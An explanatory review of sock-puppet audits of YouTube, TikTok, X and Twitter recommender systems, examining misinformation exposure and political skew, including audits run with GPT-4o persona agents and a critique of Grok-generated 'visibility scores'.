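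*Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer, 2024) found little misinformation in YouTube videos about abortion. In July 2022, shortly after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, YouTube had announced that it would remove false claims about abortion and instructions for unsafe abortions. The audit used six accounts. Four each had a history of 70 to 130 videos on one theme (feminism, anti-feminism, medicine or conspiracy theories), and two had no history. Three accounts searched only for "abortion". The other three, including the conspiracy account, used leading searches such as "abortion causes cancer". All six then followed recommendations with "abortion" in the title.

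The accounts collected 11,174 different videos. To avoid labelling them all, the researchers built a network for each account that linked every video to the ones YouTube recommended beside it, then labelled only the 1% of videos with the most prominent positions. About 4% of the labelled videos were misleading, and a much larger share debunked false claims.

That is encouraging for YouTube, but the sample was only 1% of each network, or roughly 30 to 75 videos, and one person labelled them all. Nobody had run the same audit before July 2022, so we can't tell how much the new policy contributed. The more specific findings are weaker. For example, the medical account received fewer debunking videos than the conspiracy account, but there was only one account of each type, and Tomlein and colleagues had found that even identical runs differed in about 30% of their recommendations.

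### Recent audits of TikTok and of news reading outside YouTube

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts through US connections in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model used each video's description and audio transcript to classify whether it matched the account's interests. A script played matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two. Most accounts ran for up to an hour a day over 15 days.

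In one group, 32 accounts began by searching TikTok for a single topic and watching 25 videos about it. Each topic had eight accounts, four on each side of the issue. On the "For You" feed, the accounts also liked any cooking video that appeared, to give the researchers a neutral topic for comparison. The eight politics accounts together received 5,117 videos about US politics, which soon made up 60% to 80% of their feeds. The other accounts received 735 videos about the flat earth, 126 about vaccines and 6 about climate change, and cooking eventually came to dominate their feeds. Another 32 accounts started with both cooking and a polarising topic, and cooking dominated their feeds almost from the beginning.

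Pecher and colleagues describe this as a neutralising effect on topics that attract misinformation. They doubt that popularity alone explains it, since hashtags about vaccines are roughly as popular as those about US politics. But accounts that liked accurate videos about climate change lost the topic as completely as accounts that liked denial, so if TikTok was suppressing anything there, it was suppressing the whole topic rather than just the false claims. The accounts also kept engaging with cooking videos for two weeks, so someone who ignored cooking might have kept seeing flat-earth videos for longer.

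The last four accounts liked political videos from both sides. On a scale where −1 means all the political videos are left-leaning, their feeds started at about −0.7 and moved to −0.8. This is the opposite of the Republican skew Ibrahim and colleagues found on TikTok in 2024. Pecher and colleagues think political events at the time may partly explain it. The test needs repeating because it used only four accounts and researchers have failed to reproduce some other TikTok audits.

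YouTube may also learn about its users from what they read elsewhere, because many news sites contain Google's tracking software. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation*, are testing whether this affects recommendations. Their sock puppets watch one sports video on YouTube, then visit 20 news articles and return to the YouTube homepage each day for five days. Different groups read articles from different political positions or articles that fact-checkers have judged false, and a control group reads no articles. Some sock puppets use Chrome with its default settings, which allow tracking, and others use Brave, which blocks it.

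So far the researchers have reported only a preliminary result from 100 sock puppets. They converted the videos and a set of known false claims into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the videos' lists were to the claims' lists. After the news reading, the average similarity (on a scale from −1 to 1) rose by 0.0134 in Chrome but did not rise in Brave.

This is weak evidence that tracking affects recommendations, and not yet evidence that it spreads misinformation. The researchers do not report testing whether so small a rise could be due to chance, or say whether people reading false articles would get worse recommendations than the control group. Like other ways of matching content to known false claims, their method also picks up debunking videos. Accurate news probably resembles a list of political falsehoods more than the videos YouTube recommends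 after a sports clip do, so the rise might mean only that the accounts were being recommended more news. The effect on political bias has not yet been measured.

### Recommended accounts and false election claims on Twitter

The evidence from Twitter points partly in the other direction. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, researchers at the University of Washington created 20 accounts, each of which started by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed people whom Twitter suggested under "Who to Follow", and the other half followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted.

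Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, counted how many tweets about false or misleading election claims each account could have seen in election week. They also did this for 928 real people who followed the same candidates. The figures are shares of all the tweets posted by the people each account followed:

| First candidate followed | Grew through recommendations | Grew through social ties | Real followers |
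|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.076% | 0.065% | 0.11% |
| Republican | 0.21% | 0.74% | 0.62% |

Among accounts that started with a Republican, those that followed Twitter's suggestions had far fewer chances to see false election claims than those that grew through social ties. Among accounts that started with a Democrat, the choice of method made little difference. Twitter's suggestions led the Republican-started accounts away from the right. Only 20% of the people they followed were right-leaning, compared with 79% for the accounts that grew through social ties. This probably explains the difference in exposure, because right-leaning networks shared many more false election claims in this period.

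These figures describe potential exposure, since users don't see every tweet from everyone they follow. They also concern the feature that suggests people to follow, not the system that ranks the feed. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, examined the feeds themselves, using 18 accounts built in the same way. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November 2022, a script saved the first 50 tweets in each account's algorithmic feed and the first 50 in its chronological feed, for a total of 90,544.

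The people an account followed affected the political leaning of the posts it saw much more than the choice of feed did. The researchers scored the authors whose posts appeared in each feed from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In their statistical model, switching to the algorithmic feed moved the average author score about 0.12 to the right, while having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one moved it 1.54 to the right.

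The algorithmic feed still showed more rumours to accounts with right-leaning networks, which encountered at least one false or unsupported election story in 28.3% of sessions, compared with 14.2% on the chronological feed. The share was lower on the algorithmic feed for left-leaning accounts (0.4% versus 2.5%) and higher for neutral ones (6.0% versus 2.6%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers matched tweets to stories without checking each tweet, so some may have been corrections.

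The results were different for links to unreliable websites. Right-leaning accounts saw at least one in 92.5% of chronological sessions but only 27.1% of algorithmic ones, mainly because the algorithmic feed showed them far fewer links of any kind (270 instead of 2,394). Unreliable sites made up about the same share of all links in both feeds. For left-leaning accounts, that share rose from 3.8% in the chronological feed to 9.0% in the algorithmic one, although they too saw fewer such links in total. Counting only links would have made the algorithmic feed appear to protect right-leaning users from misinformation, and would have missed the rumours that people typed out themselves.

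The experiment by Duskin and colleagues supports the claim that the follow network matters more than the choice of feed. They also take their results as evidence that user preference, more than the algorithm, determines what people see, but their accounts had no preferences. Scripts chose whom to follow, using Twitter's own suggestions for half of the accounts. The accounts also never liked or replied to anything, so the feedback loop between a user's reactions and the feed had little chance to develop.

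### How many people behave like the accounts

A sock-puppet audit estimates what a recommender system shows an account that behaves in a certain way. How much misinformation the public sees also depends on how many people behave that way. Suppose that accounts with a long conspiracy history get 40 misleading videos in every 100 recommendations, and all other accounts get one. If one user in 1,000 has such a history, the average across all users is about 1.04 per 100. If one in ten does, the average is 4.9. The audit would produce the same results in both cases.

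Few people are likely to behave exactly like these accounts. Tomlein and colleagues' scripts watched 40 conspiracy videos in a row and never clicked on a recommendation, while Haroon and colleagues' scripts always clicked on one. Haroon and colleagues say their results show what would happen if users followed the recommendations, and that they have no data on what real users click. Studies of real viewers have found less steering towards extreme videos. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit with real users, also found that YouTube's search results contained more videos opposing election misinformation than supporting it. This agrees with the mostly reassuring search results from sock puppets.

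Comparing the simulated accounts in the 2024 Twitter audit with its 928 real users gives a rough idea of how much the two can differ. Real followers of Republican candidates had a potential exposure of 0.62%, compared with 0.21% and 0.74% for the two kinds of simulated Republican account. Real followers of Democratic candidates had a potential exposure of 0.11%, higher than both kinds of simulated Democratic account.

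## Simulated accounts that test for political skew

Researchers have audited TikTok, X and YouTube for political skew by running matched left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, and the direction of the skew differs between platforms.

### TikTok during the 2024 US election

Every week from 30 April to early November 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi opened 21 new TikTok accounts, each on its own Android phone. They assigned six accounts each to New York, Texas and Georgia, chosen as a Democratic state, a Republican state and a swing state. In each state, three accounts watched Democratic videos and three watched Republican ones. The remaining three, all in Georgia, watched no political videos beforehand and served as a control group. The researchers faked each phone's GPS position, routed its traffic through their own servers and wiped the phone at the end of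 the week.

A script gave an account a political history by playing one minute of each of up to 50 recent videos from each of eight partisan channels. The account then spent six days on the "For You" feed, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. Since every account treated all recommended videos alike, a difference between two accounts in the same state had to come mainly from the partisan videos played at the start and from what TikTok had learned about other people who watch such videos.

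Only 323 of the 567 runs were usable. TikTok suspended some accounts, and the Texas phones lost their internet connection for weeks in the summer. The researchers paired opposing accounts from the same state and week, and cut the longer run in each pair to the length of the shorter. The usable runs covered more than 280,000 recommended videos.

In the published version, Ibrahim and colleagues report that Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content than Democratic-seeded ones, and that Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more cross-partisan content. Both figures are almost certainly percentage points. They add up to 19 points, which matches the overall skew of about 0.2 in the preprint. In the preprint, Democratic-seeded accounts were also 2.8 times as likely as Republican-seeded ones to receive a video from the other side, which would be hard to reconcile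 with a relative increase of only 7.5%.

Over the campaign, both groups' feeds became more aligned with their own party, and the Republican-seeded feeds changed more. This resembles asymmetric polarization more than a push of all users towards one party.

Much of the skew came from videos that attacked a party rather than supported one. According to the team's account of the project, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, Republican-seeded accounts saw anti-Republican content 5.8% of the time, while Democratic-seeded accounts saw anti-Democratic content 14.2% of the time. The Republican skew was much smaller when the researchers counted only videos that supported a party.

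The team counted every attack on Democrats as Republican-aligned, so a left-wing video attacking Joe Biden, then president, over Gaza would count as Republican content. In the preprint's data, 239 videos about Israel and Gaza were anti-Democratic and only 17 were pro-Republican, and attacks from the left may explain part of that difference. Democratic-seeded accounts also received a lot of cross-partisan content about immigration and crime, but attacks from the left are a less likely explanation there.

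The labels were fairly accurate. Three political science students labelled 500 transcripts, and the language models' majority label for political stance matched theirs in 95.7% of cases. The F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, was lower, at 0.78, so the models may have done worse on some categories. Most videos had no transcript, so the team also had people watch samples of those. Fewer of these videos were political, but the balance between the parties was not significantly different.

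It is less clear which channels accounted for the skew. Nearly 27% of the recommendations of Donald Trump's videos went to Democratic-seeded accounts, while about 15% of the recommendations of Kamala Harris's went to Republican-seeded ones. According to the published abstract, the asymmetries were concentrated among Republican channels with a large reach. In a regression in the preprint, however, videos from the top channels were less likely than others to reach accounts on the opposing side.

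### Unequal seeds and the survey of users

The Democratic and Republican seed channels differed in more than party. Ibrahim and colleagues matched them by followers and likes, but most of the Democratic channels belonged to members of Congress or party organisations, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the House Democrats of Indiana. Most of the Republican channels belonged to independent creators and commentators, such as Ben Shapiro and Tucker Carlson. TikTok's recommender may have picked up a preference for official speeches in one group of simulated accounts and for combative commentary in the other. If so, some of the difference between their feeds reflects the type of video rather than the party.

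Republican-seeded accounts also watched fewer seed videos, because some of the channels used to seed them had posted fewer than 50 videos. They averaged about 312 to 317 videos per account, depending on the state, compared with 341 to 377 for Democratic-seeded accounts. The researchers adjusted for this difference. It is also unlikely to explain the result, since a weaker signal should make a feed less co-partisan.

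The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about changes in their feeds over the previous year, to find out whether real users had noticed anything similar. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side, and to describe political content as positive and pro-Trump. But in answers to an open question about the feed as a whole, Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned a shift towards Republican or Democratic content. The researchers see the survey as support for their experiment, but the support is fairly weak, because people's memories of a feed depend on their politics as well as its content, and because a change over a year is not the same as a skew at one time.

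### Does engagement explain the skew?

A system with no rule about political parties could still favour one if people engaged more with that party's content. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated what their accounts would have seen if engagement alone had determined the recommendations. For each week, they drew random samples from all the videos their accounts had seen up to then, giving videos with higher engagement a greater chance of selection, and repeated each draw 100 times.

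They used nine measures for individual videos, including likes, comments, plays and shares, four for channels, such as the number of followers, and three combinations. Each of these 16 models had three versions, making 48 in total: one that ignored a video's age, one that penalised older videos gradually and one that penalised them steeply. If engagement explained the result, the models' samples should have had a Republican skew of about 0.2. The samples from all 48 fell well short of that, and most leaned Democratic. Republican-aligned videos did have slightly more comments, likes, plays and shares on average, but the best combination of those four measures explained only 5.7% of the skew.

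This is good evidence against a simple explanation based on visible popularity. It doesn't rule out an explanation based on engagement that only TikTok can measure, especially watch time.

The researchers therefore calculated how far Republican videos would have to lead on a hidden measure for it to explain the whole skew. That lead would have to be at least 9.4 times as large as their lead on comments, likes, plays and shares combined. The researchers consider such a measure unlikely to exist.

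But that estimate assumes that a video's chance of appearing is proportional to its score. Recommender systems usually rank videos by score and show only those near the top, so a small difference in average score can have a large effect. Suppose each party posts the same number of videos, and the scores on both sides follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the Republican average is one fifth of a standard deviation higher. If the system shows only videos that score more than two standard deviations above the Democratic average, 3.6% of Republican videos and 2.3% of Democratic ones qualify, and Republican videos make up 61% of the feed. Nobody knows whether TikTok's hidden scores look like this, but a modest difference in average score could be enough to skew the feed.

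The 48 models also leave out personal taste, since they predict the same mix for everyone. If Democrats watch attacks on their own party more than Republicans do, TikTok may have learned to send such videos to accounts that look Democratic. The researchers checked the comments for signs of this. On Republican-aligned videos, 10.3% of the comments favoured the Democrats, while 13.4% of those on Democratic-aligned videos favoured the Republicans. That difference is the opposite of what the theory implies, and it is not statistically significant. Videos with more comments from the opposing side were more likely to reach accounts on that side, but this did not explain the gap between the parties. Comments are a poor substitute for viewing data because many people watch without commenting.

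Engagement can increase hostile content on some platforms. Biswas and colleagues found that toxic and partisan videos on TikTok drew more engagement. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying the company knew that angry replies caused people to see more posts designed to enrage them. Bier said the system's prediction of replies was the largest contributor, and that X greatly reduced the problem in July 2026 by giving that prediction 15 times more weight for posts by friends. His account shows how a system could send people attacks on their own side without any rule about parties, but it doesn't show that TikTok's system did so.

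Public engagement counts can also be false. Ibrahim and colleagues mention Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which researchers identified thousands of bot-like TikTok accounts promoting the pro-Russian candidate Călin Georgescu. A platform that rewards engagement could amplify such a campaign without intending to.

The same team's earlier work makes it harder to believe that Republican content is more engaging everywhere. In a 2023 study in *PNAS Nexus*, they found that YouTube's political recommendations leaned left in the United States. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team was trying to replicate that study on another platform when it audited TikTok. The opposite results suggest that neither the team's method nor American taste in general always skews results in the same direction. They don't show which platform is more biased, because the audiences, the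 available videos and the years were different.

None of this evidence shows intent, as the team says. A rule written by TikTok to favour Republicans might have given the accounts the same videos as a system that had learned the pattern from its users. To tell the two apart, researchers would need TikTok's code, its training data or internal records of its decisions. The accounts were also at most a week old, so they cannot show how a feed develops over months of real use.

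### A smaller TikTok audit and its comment sections

A later TikTok audit, Yan and Wu's (2026) *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, matched its seed channels more closely by pairing each left-leaning channel with a right-leaning one of the same type, such as a candidate with a candidate or cable news with cable news. In a pilot, accounts that only watched partisan videos did not develop clearly political feeds, so the researchers had their accounts search for each channel by name and then watch ten of its videos. The accounts did this for five channels a day over three days, with extra days for those that needed them.

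They kept 17 of 20 accounts, nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning. These were the average shares of videos in their "For You" feeds in April 2025:

| Accounts | Left-leaning videos | Right-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 45% | 5% |
| Right-leaning | 6% | 41% |

These feeds closely matched the accounts' politics but showed no Republican skew. Left-leaning accounts received slightly more co-partisan content than right-leaning ones, and slightly less cross-partisan content. This fits the suspicion that unequal seed channels contributed to the 2024 result. But it isn't a proper replication, because the election was over, the accounts had searched as well as watched, and Yan and Wu had excluded accounts whose feeds did not match the intended politics. They used these figures only to check that the training had worked.

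Yan and Wu mainly wanted to know whether people with different politics see different comments under the same video. The trained accounts and five untrained ones opened 65 election videos from politically neutral channels. Yan and Wu had chosen videos where a language model labelled at least a quarter of the sampled comments as left-leaning and at least a quarter as right-leaning.

The researchers compared the comments two accounts saw using the Jaccard distance, which is the number of comments only one account saw divided by the number of different comments the two saw in total. If two accounts each see ten comments and have nine in common, they see 11 different comments in total, two of which only one account sees, so the distance is 2/11, or 0.18. The average distance was below 0.08 for every video, so left- and right-leaning accounts saw nearly the same comments.

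The order of the comments sometimes differed. Two accounts with the same politics may also see different orders, so Yan and Wu tested whether accounts from opposing groups differed more than accounts within a group. They ranked all pairs of accounts by how much their comment orders differed, from the most similar pair to the least, and calculated:

R = (r̄_B − r̄_W) / (N(N − 1)/4)

Here r̄_B is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r̄_W is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts. R is near 0 if political group makes no difference and 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group. With 17 accounts there are 136 pairs and the denominator is 68, so an R of 0.25 means that pairs from different groups rank 17 places higher on average than pairs from the same group. More than a quarter of the videos had an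 R above 0.25.

Yan and Wu's results show that TikTok personalised the order of comments on some videos, but not that it puts agreeable comments first. The strongest differences tended to occur on videos where one side dominated the comments, so there were few comments from the other side to promote. Yan and Wu found enough variety to examine in only five of the 14 videos with strong effects, all from C-SPAN, a public affairs broadcaster. On some of these, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top. The results for left-leaning comments went in both directions. Yan and Wu made 100 comparisons (ten positions on each of the five videos, for both kinds of comment), so around five could appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level. They present this analysis as exploratory.

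### Posts from strangers on X

Users on X choose some of what they see by following accounts, so Ye and colleagues focused on out-of-network posts, which come from accounts a user doesn't follow. They divided 120 simulated accounts into four equal groups. Left-leaning accounts followed ten left-leaning news outlets and four Democratic accounts, including Kamala Harris's. Right-leaning accounts followed a matching set of right-leaning outlets and Republican accounts. A balanced group followed moderate outlets and candidates from both sides, and a neutral group followed nobody. The accounts never liked, clicked or replied while a script saved their feeds four times a day from 2 October to 19 November 2024, collecting 9.79 million tweets.

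Compared with balanced accounts, left-leaning accounts saw more posts from left-leaning authors and fewer from Elon Musk and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Right-leaning accounts saw more conservative commentators and fewer liberal ones. Among amplified authors, average amplification was slightly higher for left-leaning accounts (36.8%) than for right-leaning ones (30.3%). A few follows were enough to produce these differences, without any likes or replies.

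The neutral accounts showed a different problem. Their feeds gave right-leaning authors more exposure than left-leaning ones, especially among the authors X recommended most:

| Authors counted | Right-leaning authors' share of exposure | Left-leaning authors' share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30.2% | 12.9% |
| Top 50 | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Top 100 | 31.4% | 20.8% |

The right received 2.3 times the left's exposure among the top 20 but only 1.5 times among the top 100. The balanced accounts, however, received a roughly even mix. If X had added the same amount of right-leaning content to every feed, theirs should have leaned right too. More likely, X defaults to generally popular authors when it knows little about a user, and many of the most popular political authors at the time were on the right. Either way, new users would get a right-leaning feed.

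Exposure was most unequal in the feeds of right-leaning accounts. Many of the amplified authors were commentators and influencers rather than elected politicians. Ye and colleagues suggest that X's preference for paid, verified accounts may help them, but they did not test this.

A single left–right score can miss some kinds of skew, especially in countries with many parties. If a system doubled the exposure of one party on the far left and an equally large one on the far right, the feed's average position might not change, even though the parties in the centre had lost much of their share. The researchers who audited X before the 2025 German election compared parties separately, so they could detect over-representation at both ends of the spectrum.

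### The claim that X favours Democratic members of Congress

The Media Research Center, a conservative American organisation, reached the opposite conclusion about X. In July 2024 it reported that the platform was promoting Democratic members of Congress and suppressing Republican ones, and Schneider repeated the claim in August 2025. The 2024 evidence came from Grok, the chatbot on X, rather than from anyone's feed.

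NewsBusters' *Exposed X Algorithm Propping Up Harris Amid Trump VP Announcement* (2024) describes the method. Staff asked Grok to rate politicians from 1 to 100 on "mass appeal", "reputation", "toxicity" and "follow", or how well an account keeps its followers. They also asked Grok eight times how much each rating counted, and averaged the answers to get weights of 38%, 30%, 21% and 11%. Harris's ratings were 85, 72, 25 and 90. If toxicity counts as 100 minus the rating, this gives:

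0.38 × 85 + 0.30 × 72 + 0.21 × 75 + 0.11 × 90 = 79.55

The published "visibility score" was 79.53, compared with 58.12 for JD Vance. The calculation is consistent, but a chatbot supplied both the ratings and the weights. The description doesn't show that Grok had access to X's internal scores, and language models readily produce plausible numbers when asked. In January 2025, when X users were sharing low scores that Grok had given them, The Week asked in *Has Elon Musk's X platform rolled out social credit score* (2025) whether X had released such a feature.

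MRC Free Speech America's *X Includes Zero Right-Leaning Media Outlets* (2025) used the same approach for news outlets. A script prompted Grok for ratings on three days, and left-leaning outlets averaged 83 points against 72 for right-leaning ones. Six of the right-leaning outlets had a reputation score of exactly 60, which looks more like a chatbot's tendency to produce round numbers than a measurement. The report also argues that Grok relies heavily on left-leaning sources and that its answers to political questions always favoured the left. If so, its ratings of conservative outlets may reflect its own bias rather than how X ranks their posts.

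According to the report, the share of right-leaning outlets with a reputation score below 65 fell from 75% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. The organisation says X suppresses accounts at that level, and it interprets the change as a drastic fall in censorship. A change in the chatbot could have produced the same difference.

Part of the claim has a basis in X's code, which included a reputation score called "Tweepcred". Musk promised in 2023 to delete it, but the organisation says it still appeared to be active in 2025. The score's existence does not show which politicians score highly or how much the scores affect a feed. To test the claim, researchers would have to count how often posts by comparable Democratic and Republican members appear in real or simulated feeds.

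Public view counts, however, make it hard to believe that X was effectively suppressing Republicans. Graham and Andrejevic studied visibility and engagement on X during the 2024 campaign and found that conservative accounts had performed better than progressive ones since July. They also cite a *Washington Post* analysis in which Republicans' tweets were far more likely to go viral and received billions more views than Democrats' tweets. These counts don't prove that the recommender system favoured Republicans, because views also depend on followers, how often people post and what users share.

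## Accounts run by language models

Most of the simulated accounts described so far followed a script, such as watching every video for ten seconds. Some newer audits instead use a language model to read each post and predict how a particular kind of person would react. Morosini and colleagues carried out the first large audit of this kind on a live platform, shortly after the 2024 US election. They wanted to separate who a user is from how the user behaves, two things that most audits change together.

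### Separating attributes from behaviour

If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old get different feeds on X, an auditor can't tell whether the cause is their ages or the posts they like. X asks for their dates of birth, but they probably also like different posts. Scripted accounts often have the same problem, because researchers usually create a "conservative" account by making it behave differently from a "liberal" one.

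Morosini and colleagues call anything the platform can see or infer about a user, such as age, a signal (s). They call the user's way of reacting to posts a policy (π). Most audits estimate this difference:

E[Y | signal s₁, policy π₁] − E[Y | signal s₀, policy π₀]

Y is the outcome, such as the percentage of toxic posts in a feed, and E means its average over many accounts. Signal and policy both change here. Morosini and colleagues keep the policy the same:

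E[Y | signal s₁, policy π] − E[Y | signal s₀, policy π]

This is the average outcome when the platform receives signal s₁ minus the average outcome when it receives signal s₀, for users who behave according to the same policy.

For example, some accounts for a 25-year-old progressive persona register with a birth date that makes them 25, and others with one that makes them 55. The language model gets the same description for both groups, so it reacts as a 25-year-old progressive in each. With invented figures, if toxic posts make up 5% of the feed for accounts shown as 25 and 6% for those shown as 55, the effect of the displayed age is one percentage point. If accounts that also behave like 55-year-olds get 9%, an ordinary audit would compare 9% with 5% and find an age gap of four points, three of which appear only when behaviour changes too.

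The agent's policy is fixed, but its actions may still differ. If X shows more angry posts to the supposed 55-year-old on the first day, the agent has more angry posts to react to, and X learns from those reactions. The measured effect includes this feedback as well as X's direct use of the birth date.

A language model isn't necessary for this separation. Juneja and Mitra had already varied the age, gender and location of new accounts that ran searches on YouTube. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) used accounts with four ages, from 13 to 40. In France and Sweden, the amount of harmful content differed by age when the accounts only scrolled, but the differences flattened when they searched for harmful keywords. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes another method, "cloning" TikTok accounts so that the copies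 have identical histories before researchers change anything. A language model's advantage is that it can react to each new post as its persona would, which lets a feedback loop develop.

### How the agents used X

Each of the 14 personas had an age, gender, race, education and home city sampled using US census data, and a political type defined by the Pew Research Center. Eight personas leaned left and six leaned right. Three of the right-leaning personas belonged to Pew's "Ambivalent Right", a group in which more people feel coldly towards Donald Trump (46%) than warmly (34%). The results for right-leaning accounts may therefore not apply to his strongest supporters.

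Morosini and colleagues planned 80 accounts per persona, 20 in each of four conditions. Baseline accounts displayed the persona's own details. Each of the other three conditions changed either the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the US state from which the account appeared to connect. X would have to infer gender from the name, so finding no effect might only mean that X did not infer it. For one persona, the original and changed locations were both in California, so the state stayed the same.

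Each account first chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. Between 5 and 28 November 2024, it was scheduled to browse eight times a day, four times on each feed, for about ten minutes each time. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the account's persona and the post's text, author and numbers of likes, retweets and replies. It then chose to like the post, follow the author, read the replies or ignore the post. It was instructed to react to at least one post in five. GPT-4o had no memory of earlier posts, so repeated exposure to a subject could not make it less likely to react.

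### What X showed them

The table gives the amplification of each kind of post in the algorithmic feed over the chronological one, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Posts | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% (13.1 to 24.5) | +8.7% (2.1 to 17.8) |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% (11.5 to 34.2) | +24.5% (16.2 to 37.2) |
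| Left-leaning | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% (−10.9 to 8.9) | −17.0% (−28.5 to −5.5) |
| Toxic | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% (50.4 to 109.7) | −4.0% (−16.7 to 12.0) |
| Polarising | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% (26.6 to 46.6) | +25.8% (14.7 to 43.1) |

Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed and about 18.4% of the algorithmic one. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% and about 6.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chronological feed already had more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although most personas were on the left. X's suggestions of whom to follow and errors in the labels may have contributed to this imbalance.

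The algorithmic feed increased right-leaning posts by about the same percentage for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. It reduced the share of left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning accounts but hardly changed it for left-leaning ones, so only right-leaning accounts got more posts from their own side.

The largest political difference was in toxic posts, which increased by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts but did not change significantly for right-leaning ones. The toxicity score measures abusive language but not whom it targets, so these may have been attacks on Democrats or angry posts by Democrats who had just lost an election. Engadget reported a similar finding by Epstein and colleagues, that X served real Democrats more divisive content. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's behavior alone produced the difference, although the two studies measured different things.

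The political skew was strongest on an account's first day, when amplification was 29.8% for right-leaning posts and −21.7% for left-leaning ones. Over the first week, the figures were 24.2% and −6.2%. Ye and colleagues similarly found that the feeds of accounts that followed nobody favoured right-leaning authors when X had little data about the accounts.

Morosini and colleagues also used these figures to test whether an agent's activity on one feed had affected the other, which would make the feeds more alike over time. Amplification fell during the first week but hardly changed afterwards, which they took as evidence against such an effect. But each period in the comparison includes the earlier ones, and half the accounts were active for 12 days or fewer, so the later figures are mostly the same data. The early fall could mean that X was learning about the accounts, as the researchers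 suggest, or that the two feeds were already influencing each other.

### The effects of age, gender and location

Morosini and colleagues estimated the effect of each signal by comparing the algorithmic lift of accounts that had the same persona but displayed different details. Across all personas, two of 18 effects were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Displaying an older age raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 1.58), and connecting from a more urban state lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.6 points (0.23 to 2.97). Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Gender had no significant effect on any outcome.

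Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If displaying an older age adds two points of political content for one persona and removes two for another, the average effect is zero even though X responded both times. The researchers therefore estimated 252 separate effects, one for each combination of 14 personas, three signals and six outcomes. About 13 would be significant by chance alone, and 26 were. For each of the six outcomes, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects on that outcome were zero.

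This is reasonable evidence that X responded to some of the signals, but it doesn't identify which personas were affected. The 252 tests also overlap because each persona's three comparisons use the same baseline accounts, so an unusual baseline group could produce several apparent effects at once. Unlike the simple count, the joint tests account for this overlap. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory.

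### Fewer accounts than the headline number

The paper's abstract and the project's web page, *Using Agents to Automate Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), state that the team deployed 1,120 agents. According to the paper's appendix, the team planned 1,120, but only 826 accounts passed verification, leaving about 15 accounts instead of 20 for each persona in each condition. Fewer than one in ten accounts were active for at least 21 days.

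Of the 280 accounts planned for each condition, 219 in the baseline group and 191 in the location group remained at the start. The researchers argue that these losses make the estimates less precise but do not bias them, because accounts in the same group are interchangeable. That is true if the losses were unrelated to how X would later treat the accounts. If X rejected some accounts because of their internet connections, the remaining accounts in the two groups may have differed in more than location. The researchers found no significant difference between conditions in how long accounts stayed active after the start.

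All the accounts were also new. X may rely more on a birth date or location when it has little other information about a user, so the effects of these signals could differ for someone who has used the platform for ten years.

### Do the agents behave like people?

The agents liked 5.8% of the posts they saw, which is not obviously unrealistic. But they opened the replies under 57.1% and reacted in some way to about 63%, although they had been asked to react to one in five. They followed only 13 authors in more than 243,000 decisions. Few people are likely to open the replies under more than half the posts they see, and X can treat a click as a sign of interest. Morosini and colleagues' prompt encouraged the agents to act, whereas *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes prompts that remind simulated users how few actions people usually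 take.

They argue that their method needs the same policy in every condition and behaviour realistic enough for X to personalise the feed, but not perfect imitation. Reaction rates ranged only from 62.5% to 63.7% across the four conditions, which supports the claim that the policy was the same in each.

Some of GPT-4o's biases cancel when the researchers compare conditions. If its habits add two points of toxic content to every account with a certain persona, subtracting one group from another removes them. But the bias remains if X responds to those habits differently depending on the age an account displays.

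The comparison between feeds is more vulnerable to bias from the agents' reactions, because those reactions can change what the algorithmic feed recommends, while the chronological feed still shows posts from followed accounts. If left-leaning agents often opened the replies under abusive posts, X may have shown them more abuse. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that such biases could affect the size of the amplification. Their 80.3% figure is for left-leaning agents, and the figure for left-leaning people could be quite different.

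Real people of the same age and politics also vary more than agents given the same prompt. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites research suggesting that language-model agents vary less than humans and can produce different results when researchers repeat a test.

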